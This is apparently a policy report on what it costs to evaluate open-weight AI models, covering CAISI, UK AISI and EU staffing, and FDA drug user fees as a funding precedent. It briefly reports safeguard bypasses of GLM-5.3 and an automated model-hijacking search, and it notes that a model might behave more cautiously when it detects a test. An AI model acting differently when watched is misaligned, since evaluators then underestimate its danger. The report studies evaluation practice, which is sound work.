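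Evaluators had to test Kimi K3 before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to a few cyber tests. Those tests still showed that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network, which it did in one of ten attempts. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in ExploitBench, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

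The Kimi K3 assessment was also the only one of the six published before the model's weights, which came out four days later. Z.ai gave evaluators a similar chance with GLM-5.3 by holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But CAISI published its findings about 20 days after the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, gives the date of CAISI's assessment and reports Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Z.ai's two-week gap and Moonshot's shorter ones for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were all less than the 22 days CAISI spent on GLM-5.2.

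### Computing costs less than people

The machine time for standard tests is cheap. UK AISI estimates that one attempt at "The Last Ones" costs roughly $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at developers' advertised prices. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 could both solve every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. UK AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual bills may have differed.

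CAISI's token limits give another rough cost estimate. CAISI lets a model use the equivalent of one million output tokens on each of 285 hacking puzzles and half a million on each of 489 software repairs. Attempting every task once would therefore use at most about 530 million tokens. That many would cost about $5,300 at the $10 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Running the weights on government servers costs more, because the evaluator pays for the chips even when they are idle. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a format that uses about one byte per parameter, so its 744 billion parameters need at least 744 gigabytes of memory. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro, nearly four times as large, would need about three such servers in the same format. Assuming each chip rents for $4 an hour, four weeks would cost about $21,500 for GLM-5.2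 and $64,500 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Running several copies to finish sooner would raise the hourly bill but shorten the rental.

Staff cost more than computing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that one technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, or about $27,000 for four weeks. It budgets only 8% of the cost of staff and their overheads for computing, which looks too low for the largest open models. For a team of six over four weeks, 8% would be about $14,000, not enough to rent even the single server for GLM-5.2 for the whole period.

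Neither CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 nor IFP's budget gives the cost of one evaluation. IFP does estimate that a fully equipped CAISI would need $13.7 million a year to run evaluations and follow AI developments around the world. Divided among the 40 covered models from the previous section, that is about $340,000 each. Testing alone should cost less, since the $13.7 million also pays for work on closed models and for studying how other countries use AI. IFP budgets another $24.6 million a year for building tests and writing standards, which would add $615,000 per model if divided among the same 40.

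An uplift study could easily cost as much as the rest of an evaluation. Paying 50 beginners $50 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $100,000, and laboratory space and the biologists who design the task and grade the results would add to that. Recruitment and ethical approval could also take longer than all the automated testing. It would make sense to reserve these studies for models that do unusually well on the cheaper biology tests.

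### What would change the cost

Evaluators can save a lot by reusing tests. Once CAISI has run a set of tests on the leading American models, it can compare every new open-weight model with those results. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft methods that could also make it easier for one organisation to rely on another's work. Evaluators currently duplicate a fair amount of work. For example, CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all tested GLM-5.3's hacking skills within about two months of its weights coming out. Some repetition is a useful check, particularly when one of the testers is a competitor, but a government with 40 models to evaluate could not repeat every test.

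Statistics can also reduce the number of questions. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, which gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance that a model answers correctly is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the chance is one half. On the scale in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, a model 400 points stronger has ten times the odds, so it would solve the same question about ten times in eleven. Once evaluators know the difficulties from earlier models, they can estimate a new model's ability from a sample of questions and predict its score on the others. CAISI did this for part of DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking score. The price is less certainty, as with Kimi K3, whose overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider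 margin of error than those of other models.

AI can take over some of the expert work too. CAISI has a system that searches for ways to hijack a particular model by trying attacks and building on those that work. Irregular used AI agents to help review its transcripts. Agents should make reading transcripts much faster, but experts will still need to check the passages that affect a decision, especially if a competitor of the developer made the agent.

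Other changes raise costs. Longer tasks use more computing, produce longer transcripts and take more effort to build. UK AISI's computing limit for an attempt at a network attack is 40 times its limit for a short cyber task. "The Last Ones" has no people or software defending it, but evaluators will probably need harder networks that do as models improve.

Tests also go out of date, and CAISI's record suggests that IFP is optimistic in expecting that most could run for many years before they need major updates. In November 2025, CAISI measured Kimi K2 Thinking's hacking skills with two tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench. By July 2026 it listed both as "historical" and had moved on to harder ones. Its mathematics tests now hardly distinguish between models. On one, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Replacing such tests takes up the time of experts who would otherwise be evaluating new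 models.

Evaluators can also misjudge a model that recognises a test. If the model has memorised the code in the test, as GLM-5.3 had, evaluators overestimate its ability. If it detects that it is being tested, it might behave more cautiously than it would in use, and evaluators could underestimate the danger. Cutting off the internet solves neither problem. Experts have to spend time writing new tests that look more like real work and reading more of the model's reasoning.

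### Four weeks for each model

In later sections, we assume that one team spends four weeks on each covered model. The cost depends on the size of the team, which we guess is six people: two engineers, two cyber specialists, a biologist, and someone to lead the work and write the report.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six staff for four weeks | IFP's $350,000 a year each | $162,000 |
| Other overheads | IFP's 10% of staff cost | $16,000 |
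| Outside experts | IFP's 10% of the two items above | $18,000 |
| Computers | One to three servers at an assumed $4 per chip-hour | $22,000 to $65,000 |
| Total | | About $220,000 to $260,000 |

A team of ten would bring the total to between $350,000 and $390,000. These figures exclude the cost of building tests, which IFP budgets for separately, and the cost of an uplift study.

Four weeks is reasonable for a new model that might be among the most capable open-weight models. It gives evaluators 20 working days, six more than CAISI had for GLM-5.2, and they would need the extra time to repeat tests without safeguards, check biology answers and read transcripts. CAISI spent a week on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a check that quick would probably be enough for a small update to a model the team already knew. Four weeks would be too short if the biology results were worrying enough to need an uplift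 study. A team that evaluated one model at a time without breaks could complete 13 evaluations a year.

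## How many evaluators do governments have, and can they hire more?

The United States, Britain and the European Union together have roughly 170 people in the offices that test advanced AI models. About 30 work at CAISI in the United States, just over 100 are technical staff at UK AISI, and just over 40 are in the safety unit of the EU's AI Office. Only some of them spend their time testing. Britain has shown that a government can hire dozens of good evaluators, but none of CAISI's six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026.

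| Office | Staff | Models or evaluations so far | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About 30 (unofficial) | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | 34 posts, if Congress grants the 2027 request |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | More than 30 models by December 2025 | Not stated |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | More than 40 | Could not demand access to models until August 2026 | About 40 posts in 2027, shared with the compliance unit |

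The CAISI figure is an estimate, because NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives staff numbers only for the agency's AI work as a whole, which had 93 posts in 2026 and includes another laboratory's programme. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which would put CAISI at around 30. CAISI's base funding of $11 million is consistent with that, since it would pay for 31 people at IFP's figure of $350,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

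The AI Security Institute says it has "100+" technical staff, while The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the whole workforce at roughly 100. Many of these people do work that has little to do with approving a release. They study how to keep AI systems under human control and how AI might manipulate people, and they give out more than £15 million in grants. In October 2026 the institute published a study of open-weight protein models, which found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked but that retraining might undo it. Studies like this improve later evaluations, but under a mandate the institute would need the same biologists to evaluate models awaiting release.

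The EU figure comes from a European Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, and that most safety unit staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission's *European AI Office* page gives a total of 125, probably because it is older. The safety and compliance units had a combined 71 people in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The 40 new posts would bring that to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

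### How much testing these offices do

The often-repeated figure of 40 evaluations at CAISI seems to come from NIST's 5 May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It is a running total since CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, so the average is about 16 a year, although the pace has probably risen since the early months. The total includes unreleased models, and NIST doesn't give the length or depth of each evaluation. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, which is good preparation for testing open-weight models.

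UK AISI has a similar record. It had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), or about 15 a year. Neither office has averaged close to 40 a year, the number assumed for a mandate on open-weight models. Both have tested mostly closed models, and they would presumably have to keep testing those too.

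Three teams of six, each taking four weeks per model, could finish 39 evaluations a year if they worked every week of the year. The realistic minimum for 40 models is therefore four teams, or 24 people. At CAISI's past average of 16 evaluations a year with 30 people, 40 evaluations would require 75 people, assuming output rises in proportion to staff. Much of the difference is probably staff who build tests, write standards and deal with companies, and an evaluation office would still need most of them.

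The US administration's 2027 budget request would give CAISI another $16 million and 34 posts, roughly doubling its staff. With the money, NIST aims to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year from 2029. Without it, the target is four or five a year. These targets understate CAISI's work, because it tests more models than it writes about publicly, but NIST clearly wasn't preparing for anything like a mandate.

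### The $84 million estimate

IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of what CAISI needs, pricing two versions of the office. A "limited" CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. An "equipped" CAISI, at $84 million, could carry out everything the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. IFP talked to people at evaluation organisations and compared its staffing figures with those of UK AISI and similar bodies.

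The equipped version has four workstreams. Dividing the cost of each by IFP's $350,000 per technical employee gives a rough headcount.

| Workstream | Cost a year | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Building evaluations and writing standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
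| Total | $52 million | About 150 |

The other $32 million covers support staff and everything besides pay. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, then adds 10% for other overheads. Contracts and grants add 10% of that staff-and-overhead base, and computing adds 8%. So

total cost = staff cost × 1.10 × 1.18

A total of $84 million implies about $65 million in staff costs, enough to pay for 185 people at the same rate. The limited version would pay for about 57. The 185 includes more support staff than IFP's ratio would produce, so $84 million is probably generous for these tasks, and IFP calls it an upper figure.

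IFP bases the $350,000 on a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this salary by 1.8, which is close to NIST's actual ratio of running costs to salaries. IFP uses the same figure for all staff, so it overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

NIST's budget request implies a cost per employee close to IFP's estimate. NIST requests $16.05 million for 34 posts, or $472,000 each, and IFP's method gives $454,000 including overheads, contracts and computing. But the two budgets divide the money differently. NIST would pay its scientists an average of $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade, and spend more on equipment and outside contracts than IFP allows. IFP's 8% would provide about $1 million for computing for 34 people, while NIST requests $1.8 million for equipment alone, which is another reason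 to think that 8% is too low.

Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks the center needs a similar total, close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

### Assumptions that might fail

IFP's plan depends most on the assumption that tests last for years. IFP expects CAISI to hire many engineers at the start, build the main evaluations, and then move those engineers to other work, such as running the evaluations. If tests keep going out of date as fast as CAISI's hacking tests have, most of the 70 people in the second workstream would have to keep building new ones. The yearly budget would still be $84 million, but the engineers IFP expects to free up for running evaluations would not be available.

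Evaluators can reuse some of their work. They can keep the software that runs a test and replace the questions, and UK AISI gives away its software, Inspect. They can also make simulated networks harder in stages. Even so, planning for 39 people running evaluations would be safer than counting on more joining later.

IFP also expects the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so CAISI would need fewer people of its own. But those departments have other priorities, and CAISI can't require them to lend staff.

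IFP priced a voluntary programme. A mandate would add work outside its four workstreams, such as handling developers' appeals and defending decisions in court. But an office that evaluated only open-weight models would not need 29 people for outreach and international standards. The limited version, with 57 people, could just about staff four teams of six if other agencies built many of the tests.

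### Why a bigger budget would not quickly produce evaluators

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with a budget of about $100 million, the main limit would be the cost of scarce experts and of secure computing for classified work, because testing a model takes much less computing than training one.

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring more evaluators. In December 2025 NIST offered between $120,579 and $195,200 for an AI research scientist at CAISI. Researchers at the leading AI companies commonly earn several times as much, including shares. The people evaluators most need, such as those who can turn a software flaw into a working attack, also have offers from security firms and intelligence agencies. NIST's 34 proposed posts include only two for senior specialists in offensive hacking and none with biology in the title. Four evaluation teams of the kind described earlier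 would need eight cyber specialists and four biologists.

CAISI can't hire from the whole field either. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* says employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, and many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. A NIST vacancy notice for a technical post on the team that assesses frontier models also requires a drug test and a yearly declaration of financial interests. The new employee may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. The appointment can last up to four years without a new competition. These terms aren't unreasonable for government work, but a researcher with a permanent offer from a laboratory would need a strong reason to accept them.

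Evaluators may also need security clearances, which can take months. NIST says CAISI's official task is now to lead "unclassified evaluations", although CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. An evaluator without a clearance can run most of the standard hacking tests but cannot compare a model's answers with secret information about real weapons. Making that comparison is one of the main reasons to have a government do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no usable arrangements yet for clearing CAISI staff and sharing such data.

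In its budget, NIST requests 34 posts but expects only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year, because it assumes that slow recruitment will leave the posts empty for a quarter of the time on average. New staff then have to learn the tests before they can lead an evaluation.

Conflicts of interest leave small teams with even fewer people to test some models. The best evaluators have often worked at the companies whose models they will test, and the Institute for Security and Technology considers some movement between government and industry nearly unavoidable. It recommends rules on recusal (stepping aside from cases that involve a former employer) and cooling-off periods. If one of a team's two cyber specialists used to work at Meta, a recusal rule would leave only the other to test Meta's models.

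Evaluators of open-weight models may have a conflict of interest that ordinary recusal rules would miss. Most of the large open-weight models are Chinese, so few American evaluators will have worked for their developers. But an evaluator who came from OpenAI or Anthropic and still holds shares there could benefit if the government delayed a free competitor. The annual financial declaration should reveal such holdings. The agency would have to decide whether owning shares in any AI company disqualifies someone, and a rule that did so would exclude many of the people it wants to hire.

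CAISI has stopped hiring, however, which is a more immediate obstacle than the shortage of candidates. In March 2026 the office was looking for AI experts to join its expanding work (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*), but by 30 September no team was hiring. NIST gives no reason. A lack of money or the lack of a permanent director could explain the change, and better recruitment methods would solve neither problem.

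### What has worked

The usual proposal is to copy the hiring powers of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department programme that subsidises semiconductor factories. OpenAI suggested in June 2026 that CAISI should get similar powers so that it could recruit quickly and pay competitively. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that these powers would speed up hiring but not close the pay gap. There is little public evidence on how well CHIPS hiring worked, so it is hard to say who is right.

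CAISI can already hire with some of that speed. NIST advertised the technical post under direct-hire authority, which the government grants for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. It lets managers skip the normal ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. But in March 2026 NIST (2026) was still asking its outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. New powers would therefore help most if they raised the limit on pay. IFP points out that NIST can already exceed the normal cap for senior researchers through special scientific grades or jobs outside the standard civil service system.

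Borrowing staff is quicker than hiring. CAISI leads the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Evaluators from these agencies can take part in CAISI's tests. The taskforce has kept growing, which suggests that the agencies find it worthwhile, but NIST has not said how many hours they contribute. Under a mandate with deadlines, CAISI would need those experts on fixed dates, which an informal group can't guarantee.

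The Energy Department's national laboratories are probably the best source of security-cleared specialists in nuclear and biological weapons. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the department, according to Transformer, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put the whole testing programme there. A move would bring evaluators closer to those specialists and to the department's supercomputers. It would do less to increase the number of people who know how to get the best performance out of a new language model.

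CAISI can also borrow people from universities and some non-profit organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. IFP considers these assignments a stopgap that would not be enough even for the limited version of the office. Fellowships are an even smaller source of staff. At the end of September, the only recruitment route on CAISI's careers page was a National Academies research associateship with the team that studies how AI performs in everyday use. IFP wants Congress to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could accept private money for much larger fellowships. If AI companies were among the donors, the conflict of interest would return in another form.

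Sharing tests saves staff time. CAISI has agreements with organisations including METR, RAND, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University that give it access to private tests and data. For a small office, this access may help as much as hiring several more engineers, since building tests is the largest item in IFP's budget.

Britain provides the best evidence that a government can recruit evaluators. UK AISI's senior staff have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute offers them a budget of £66 million a year, long-term commitments, priority use of national supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion, and early access to the leading models. The Star interviewed a Harvard-educated computer scientist who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. One person's choice is weak evidence, but the institute has more than 100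 technical employees, which is hard to explain unless interesting work makes up for some of the difference in pay.

UK AISI's record of finding vulnerabilities probably also helps it attract applicants. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CAISI may have reported problems privately.

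The EU has had mixed results in hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that two early recruitment rounds brought in 27 technology specialists but left the posts of safety unit head and lead scientific adviser empty. The Commission has since named an Oxford professor, Alessandro Abate, as chief scientific adviser. One of the safety unit's early recruits came from UK AISI. If governments all expand at once, they will partly be hiring each other's evaluators, so three separate mandates would strain the supply much more than one shared system.

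### A difficult year for CAISI's staff

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to that company. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since been acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November.

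Burns's removal is a discouraging example for researchers considering leaving an AI lab for government. Experience at a leading AI company is the qualification CAISI most needs in its senior staff, but it seems to have counted against Burns. A researcher could reasonably worry about giving up a high salary and shares for a job that might end within a week.

Two former government officials, speaking anonymously in the same story, said that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that closer contact with the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

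UK AISI is close to the head of government, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and this seems to have increased its influence. Under a mandate, that closeness would be a problem if politicians could change an evaluation's result. A Chinese developer would then have grounds to call an unfavourable result a trade barrier, and the public would have grounds to doubt a favourable one for an American company.

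The Associated Press also reports staff departures at CAISI but gives no number. CAISI has continued to publish some work, so the AP overstates the change when it describes the center as having stopped publishing its research. CAISI released assessments of three Chinese models between July and September, and NIST's list of publications now includes new draft guidance on uplift studies and incident response. Any remaining restriction on publishing may apply only to American models.

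Even a partial restriction could make it harder to keep people. Public research and real influence are two of the main things a government office can offer experts who could earn more elsewhere. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline in the summer, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's findings had little effect on the decision. A mandate would at least give evaluators' work a clear legal purpose, which might attract people whom the present arrangement does not.

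British evaluators face some uncertainty too. In July 2026 the new government decided to break up the department that houses UK AISI and move science and technology into a larger business department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords quoted in Computer Weekly, expects the reorganisation to take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. He asked for assurances that the institute would keep up its momentum.

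In the United States, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law. Transformer suggests the added stability might help CAISI recruit. The act would make the office harder to abolish, but it would probably not prevent a president from dismissing another director.

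## How do drug-company fees pay for drug review, and what have they done?

Drug companies paid for 78% of American drug review in 2024, and a new drug now typically gets through review in 12 months or less, compared with 29 months in the late 1980s. Much of the speedup probably came from hiring more reviewers, which public money could also have paid for. But Congress had not provided that money, and the fees came with review deadlines. The fees also gave the industry a say in how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works, and they did not stop the agency from cutting thousands of staff in 2025.

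### Why drug companies agreed to pay

The 29-month average comes from ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief by the US health department's policy office. The drugs in the backlog included antibiotics, heart medicines and treatments for AIDS. FDA did not have enough staff to review them promptly, or even to hold all the required meetings with companies. Companies often did not know how far along their applications were.

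Review times varied widely between FDA's divisions, which made it hard for companies to plan a launch, according to the *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. Each month of delay also cost companies sales, and patient groups wanted the drugs. In 1992 the industry agreed to pay fees if FDA would commit to faster reviews.

The legal argument for fees took much longer to settle. Under US government guidance dating from 1959, taxes were supposed to pay for services that benefit the public broadly. A Supreme Court decision in the early 1980s clarified part of the law, and officials eventually concluded that FDA could charge companies if appropriations still paid for the public-health share of the work. Drug review benefits both patients and companies, so the split between fees and appropriations is partly a political choice.

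### An application fee and an annual fee

A company pays an application fee when it submits a drug for review. In the financial year that began on 1 October 2026, this fee is $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data and half that if it doesn't, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The company also pays a programme fee of $416,857 a year for each approved prescription product on the market. It owes at most five programme fees a year, or about $2.1 million, for the products in one approved application.

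FDA works out both fees from the total it needs to raise. By law, application fees must provide 20% of the total and annual fees 80%:

application fee = 0.20 × revenue target ÷ expected applications

annual fee = 0.80 × revenue target ÷ expected fee-paying products

The fee revenue target for 2026 was $1.556 billion. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) estimated 66.5 full applications, the average of the previous ten years, and set the fee for a full application at about $4.68 million. An application without clinical data counted as half. The agency expected to charge the annual fee on 2,815 products, after waivers and exemptions, so it set that fee at $442,213 per product.

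FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* describes the fees as pooled and "not a fee for service", so a company's money does not pay for its own review. The fees cover meetings about drugs still in trials, changes to drugs already on sale, inspections and some safety monitoring. This range of work helps explain why the annual fee raises so much more than the application fee. FDA's two main review centres received only 127 new applications in 2024 but had nearly 12,000 active files on drugs in commercial development.

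Small firms can get the fee waived on their first application. FDA can also waive or reduce a fee to protect public health or to avoid a serious barrier to innovation, and some products for rare diseases are exempt. The fees are a minor expense for most companies. ASPE estimates that they make up about 1% of the cost of developing a drug, once the cost of failed drugs is included. Prescription drug fees totaled $1.15 billion in 2021, about 0.2% of what Americans spent on prescription drugs.

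The annual fee makes FDA's income much steadier. Application fees alone would have left a large hole in 2023 and a smaller one in 2024:

| Financial year | Application fees, target | Application fees, collected | Annual fees, target | Annual fees, collected | Share of total target collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $262 million | $160 million | $1,048 million | $1,101 million | 96% |
| 2024 | $284 million | $214 million | $1,138 million | $1,206 million | Almost 100% |
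| 2025 | $296 million | $293 million | $1,183 million | $1,123 million | 96% |

The 2023 fee implies that FDA expected about 81 full applications, but it collected fees for only 49.5. Part of the gap arose because FDA forgot to subtract refunds when it counted past applications to set the 2023 and 2024 fees, so it divided its revenue target by too large a number and set the fee too low. It still collected nearly all the money it had planned for, because companies pay annual fees on thousands of existing products regardless of how many new ones they submit.

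### Deadlines for decisions

In exchange for the fees, FDA accepts performance goals. It aims to decide on a standard application within 10 months of accepting it for review, and on a priority application within six (Gaffney 2025, *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs*). Dozens of other goals cover meetings, replies to questions and similar tasks. FDA publishes reports on how often it meets its goals.

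Median approval times are now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). About two months of each is the time FDA takes to accept an application for review.

FDA can meet a review-time goal without approving the drug, by sending a "complete response letter" that tells the company what it must fix to get approval. The Chamber, a business lobby, complains that FDA sends too many of these letters, often over factory problems, for drugs it later approves. A company that gets one may receive its answer on time and still wait much longer to sell the drug.

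If FDA misses the date, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Companies bear the cost of any delay, so they have an interest in reviewers who can work quickly.

### A new deal every five years

FDA's power to charge fees lasts five years at a time. Before each renewal, FDA negotiates with the industry's trade groups, mainly the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO). They agree on how much the companies will pay and what FDA will do with the money. The resulting commitment letter lists the performance goals, the types of meeting companies can request, and plans for hiring and technology.

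The public can comment on a draft. FDA must then send Congress the final version by 15 January of the year the fees expire, and Congress has until the end of September to pass a law. According to Brossi, Werner and Reynolds (2026) in *FDA User Fee Talks Offer Clues On Upcoming Reforms*, everyone involved considers this law "must pass". Members of Congress therefore try to attach other changes to it, some with little connection to fees.

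A five-year fee agreement gives FDA time to recruit and train people without worrying about next year's budget, but negotiators may misjudge the workload. Medical device companies pay fees under a similar arrangement, and their 2017 agreement provided for about 2,350 early consultations a year. ASPE notes that requests in the following years exceeded this by as many as 1,000.

### How FDA adjusts the total

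Drug fees have several built-in corrections for changes during the five years. For 2026, FDA built up its target as follows:

| Item | Amount | How FDA sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $1,434.4 million | Previous year's total, without reserve or direct-cost adjustments |
| Inflation | $72.2 million | Growth in staff costs and Washington prices |
| Hiring and retention | $4.0 million | Fixed by law |
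| Workload | $0 | Forecast of staff needed |
| New posts | $4.9 million | Fixed by law |
| Reserve | $0 | Keeps savings within set limits |
| Other direct costs | $40.6 million | Fixed by law, plus inflation |
| Total | $1,556.0 million | |

The inflation formula gives staff costs a weight of 63%, their average share of spending on drug review. FDA's cost per employee had risen by an average of 5.4% a year and prices in the Washington area by 4.3%, so the inflation adjustment was 5.0%. An adjustment based on consumer prices alone would have been too low to keep the same number of reviewers.

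To calculate the workload adjustment, FDA forecasts how many applications, meetings and other submissions it will receive, then uses staff time records to estimate how many people it will need. Managers consider whether the agency could use more money that year. FDA then converts the extra staff into dollars and adds that amount to the fees.

For 2026, the forecast for FDA's main drug centre was 127 new applications, up from 115 in 2024, but FDA decided that its expected income would pay for any extra staff. It had added about $37 million through this adjustment over the previous three years. The forecasts date from autumn 2024, a year before the fees took effect. Forecasting a year ahead may work for drugs, which spend years in trials that FDA already knows about, but AI developers give far less notice of their models.

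FDA can carry unspent fees into the next year. The law requires it to raise fees if its reserve would fall below 10 weeks of spending and to lower them if it would rise above 14 weeks. A week of spending was $29.1 million in 2026, so the limits were $291 million and $408 million. The reserve protects the agency if applications drop or Congress is late with a budget, and the upper limit stops it from saving up companies' money indefinitely.

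### Keeping taxpayers' money in the system

To keep Congress from replacing its own funding for drug review with fees, the law has a "trigger" that bars FDA from collecting and using fees unless three conditions hold. The agency's general appropriation must be at least as large as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. FDA must also spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. And Congress must include the fee amounts in its yearly spending laws, so the fees still depend partly on the annual budget.

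Gaffney reports that the spending condition required FDA to spend at least $278.5 million of public money on drug review in 2024, and that it spent $395.0 million. FDA could have cut about $116 million and still met the condition. A slightly larger cut would have put all the drug fees at risk, and FDA spent nearly $1.4 billion of fee money that year. The margins were much smaller for medical devices (16%) and generic drugs (17%).

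The trigger has kept some public money in drug review, but the public's share has still shrunk. Fees paid for 7% of the programme in 1993 and 78% in 2024, according to Eglovitch (2025), *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*. In the same period, the programme's cost rose from roughly $135 million to $1.7 billion. The law only requires Congress to keep pace with its 1997 contribution, so Congress can leave companies to pay for almost all the growth.

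Fees from all FDA-regulated industries provided none of the agency's budget in 1992, about half in 2020 and 46% in 2022. They cover nearly 51% in 2026, a record, according to National Law Review's *FDA's Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda* (2026). The agency-wide share is lower than the share for drug review mainly because taxes pay for most of FDA's work on food. The agency-wide share also includes tobacco regulation, which is funded entirely by fees.

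### Did the fees make reviews faster?

FDA reviews became much faster after 1992, but they may already have been speeding up. Darrow and colleagues (2020), whose study is one of several that ASPE summarises, estimated that the average review took more than three years in 1983 and less than one in 2017. If their figures are comparable with the 29-month average, reviews had shortened by at least seven months before companies began paying fees.

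Every new drug application came under the fee system at about the same time, so it is hard to say what would have happened without it. Berndt and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the fall in approval times to the fees.

Reviews most likely got faster because there were more reviewers. Carpenter and colleagues (2003) found that each 100 additional staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months, and that the amount of money mattered more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. If they are right, Congress could have achieved most of the speedup by appropriating more money.

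The wait can't have kept falling by 3.3 months per 100 added staff for long, because at that rate FDA would have needed only about 515 more people to cut it from 29 months to 12. In 2024, FDA spent $918 million in fees on salaries and benefits, enough for nearly 4,800 people at the agency's average cost. Many of them do work other than reviewing applications, such as advising companies on trials or monitoring drugs already on sale. The first few hundred reviewers probably cleared the worst delays, and later ones shortened the wait less.

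Generic drugs provide a rough comparison because their makers paid no such fees until 2012, twenty years after fees began paying for brand-name reviews. By then FDA had a backlog of generic applications. After the generic fees began, the median number of approvals rose from 284 a year to 588 a year between 2013 and 2018. Some of this increase came from FDA working through old applications, for which companies paid a special one-time fee. Still, before the generic fees began, FDA's delays were much longer for generics than for brand-name drugs, which is fairly good evidence that the money helped.

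Part of the gain in speed may have come from asking for less evidence. Darrow and colleagues found that FDA had come to accept less data, and more "surrogate" measures, such as laboratory results, in place of how long patients lived or how they felt. Since 2020, more than half of new applications have had at least one special designation, such as priority review or accelerated approval.

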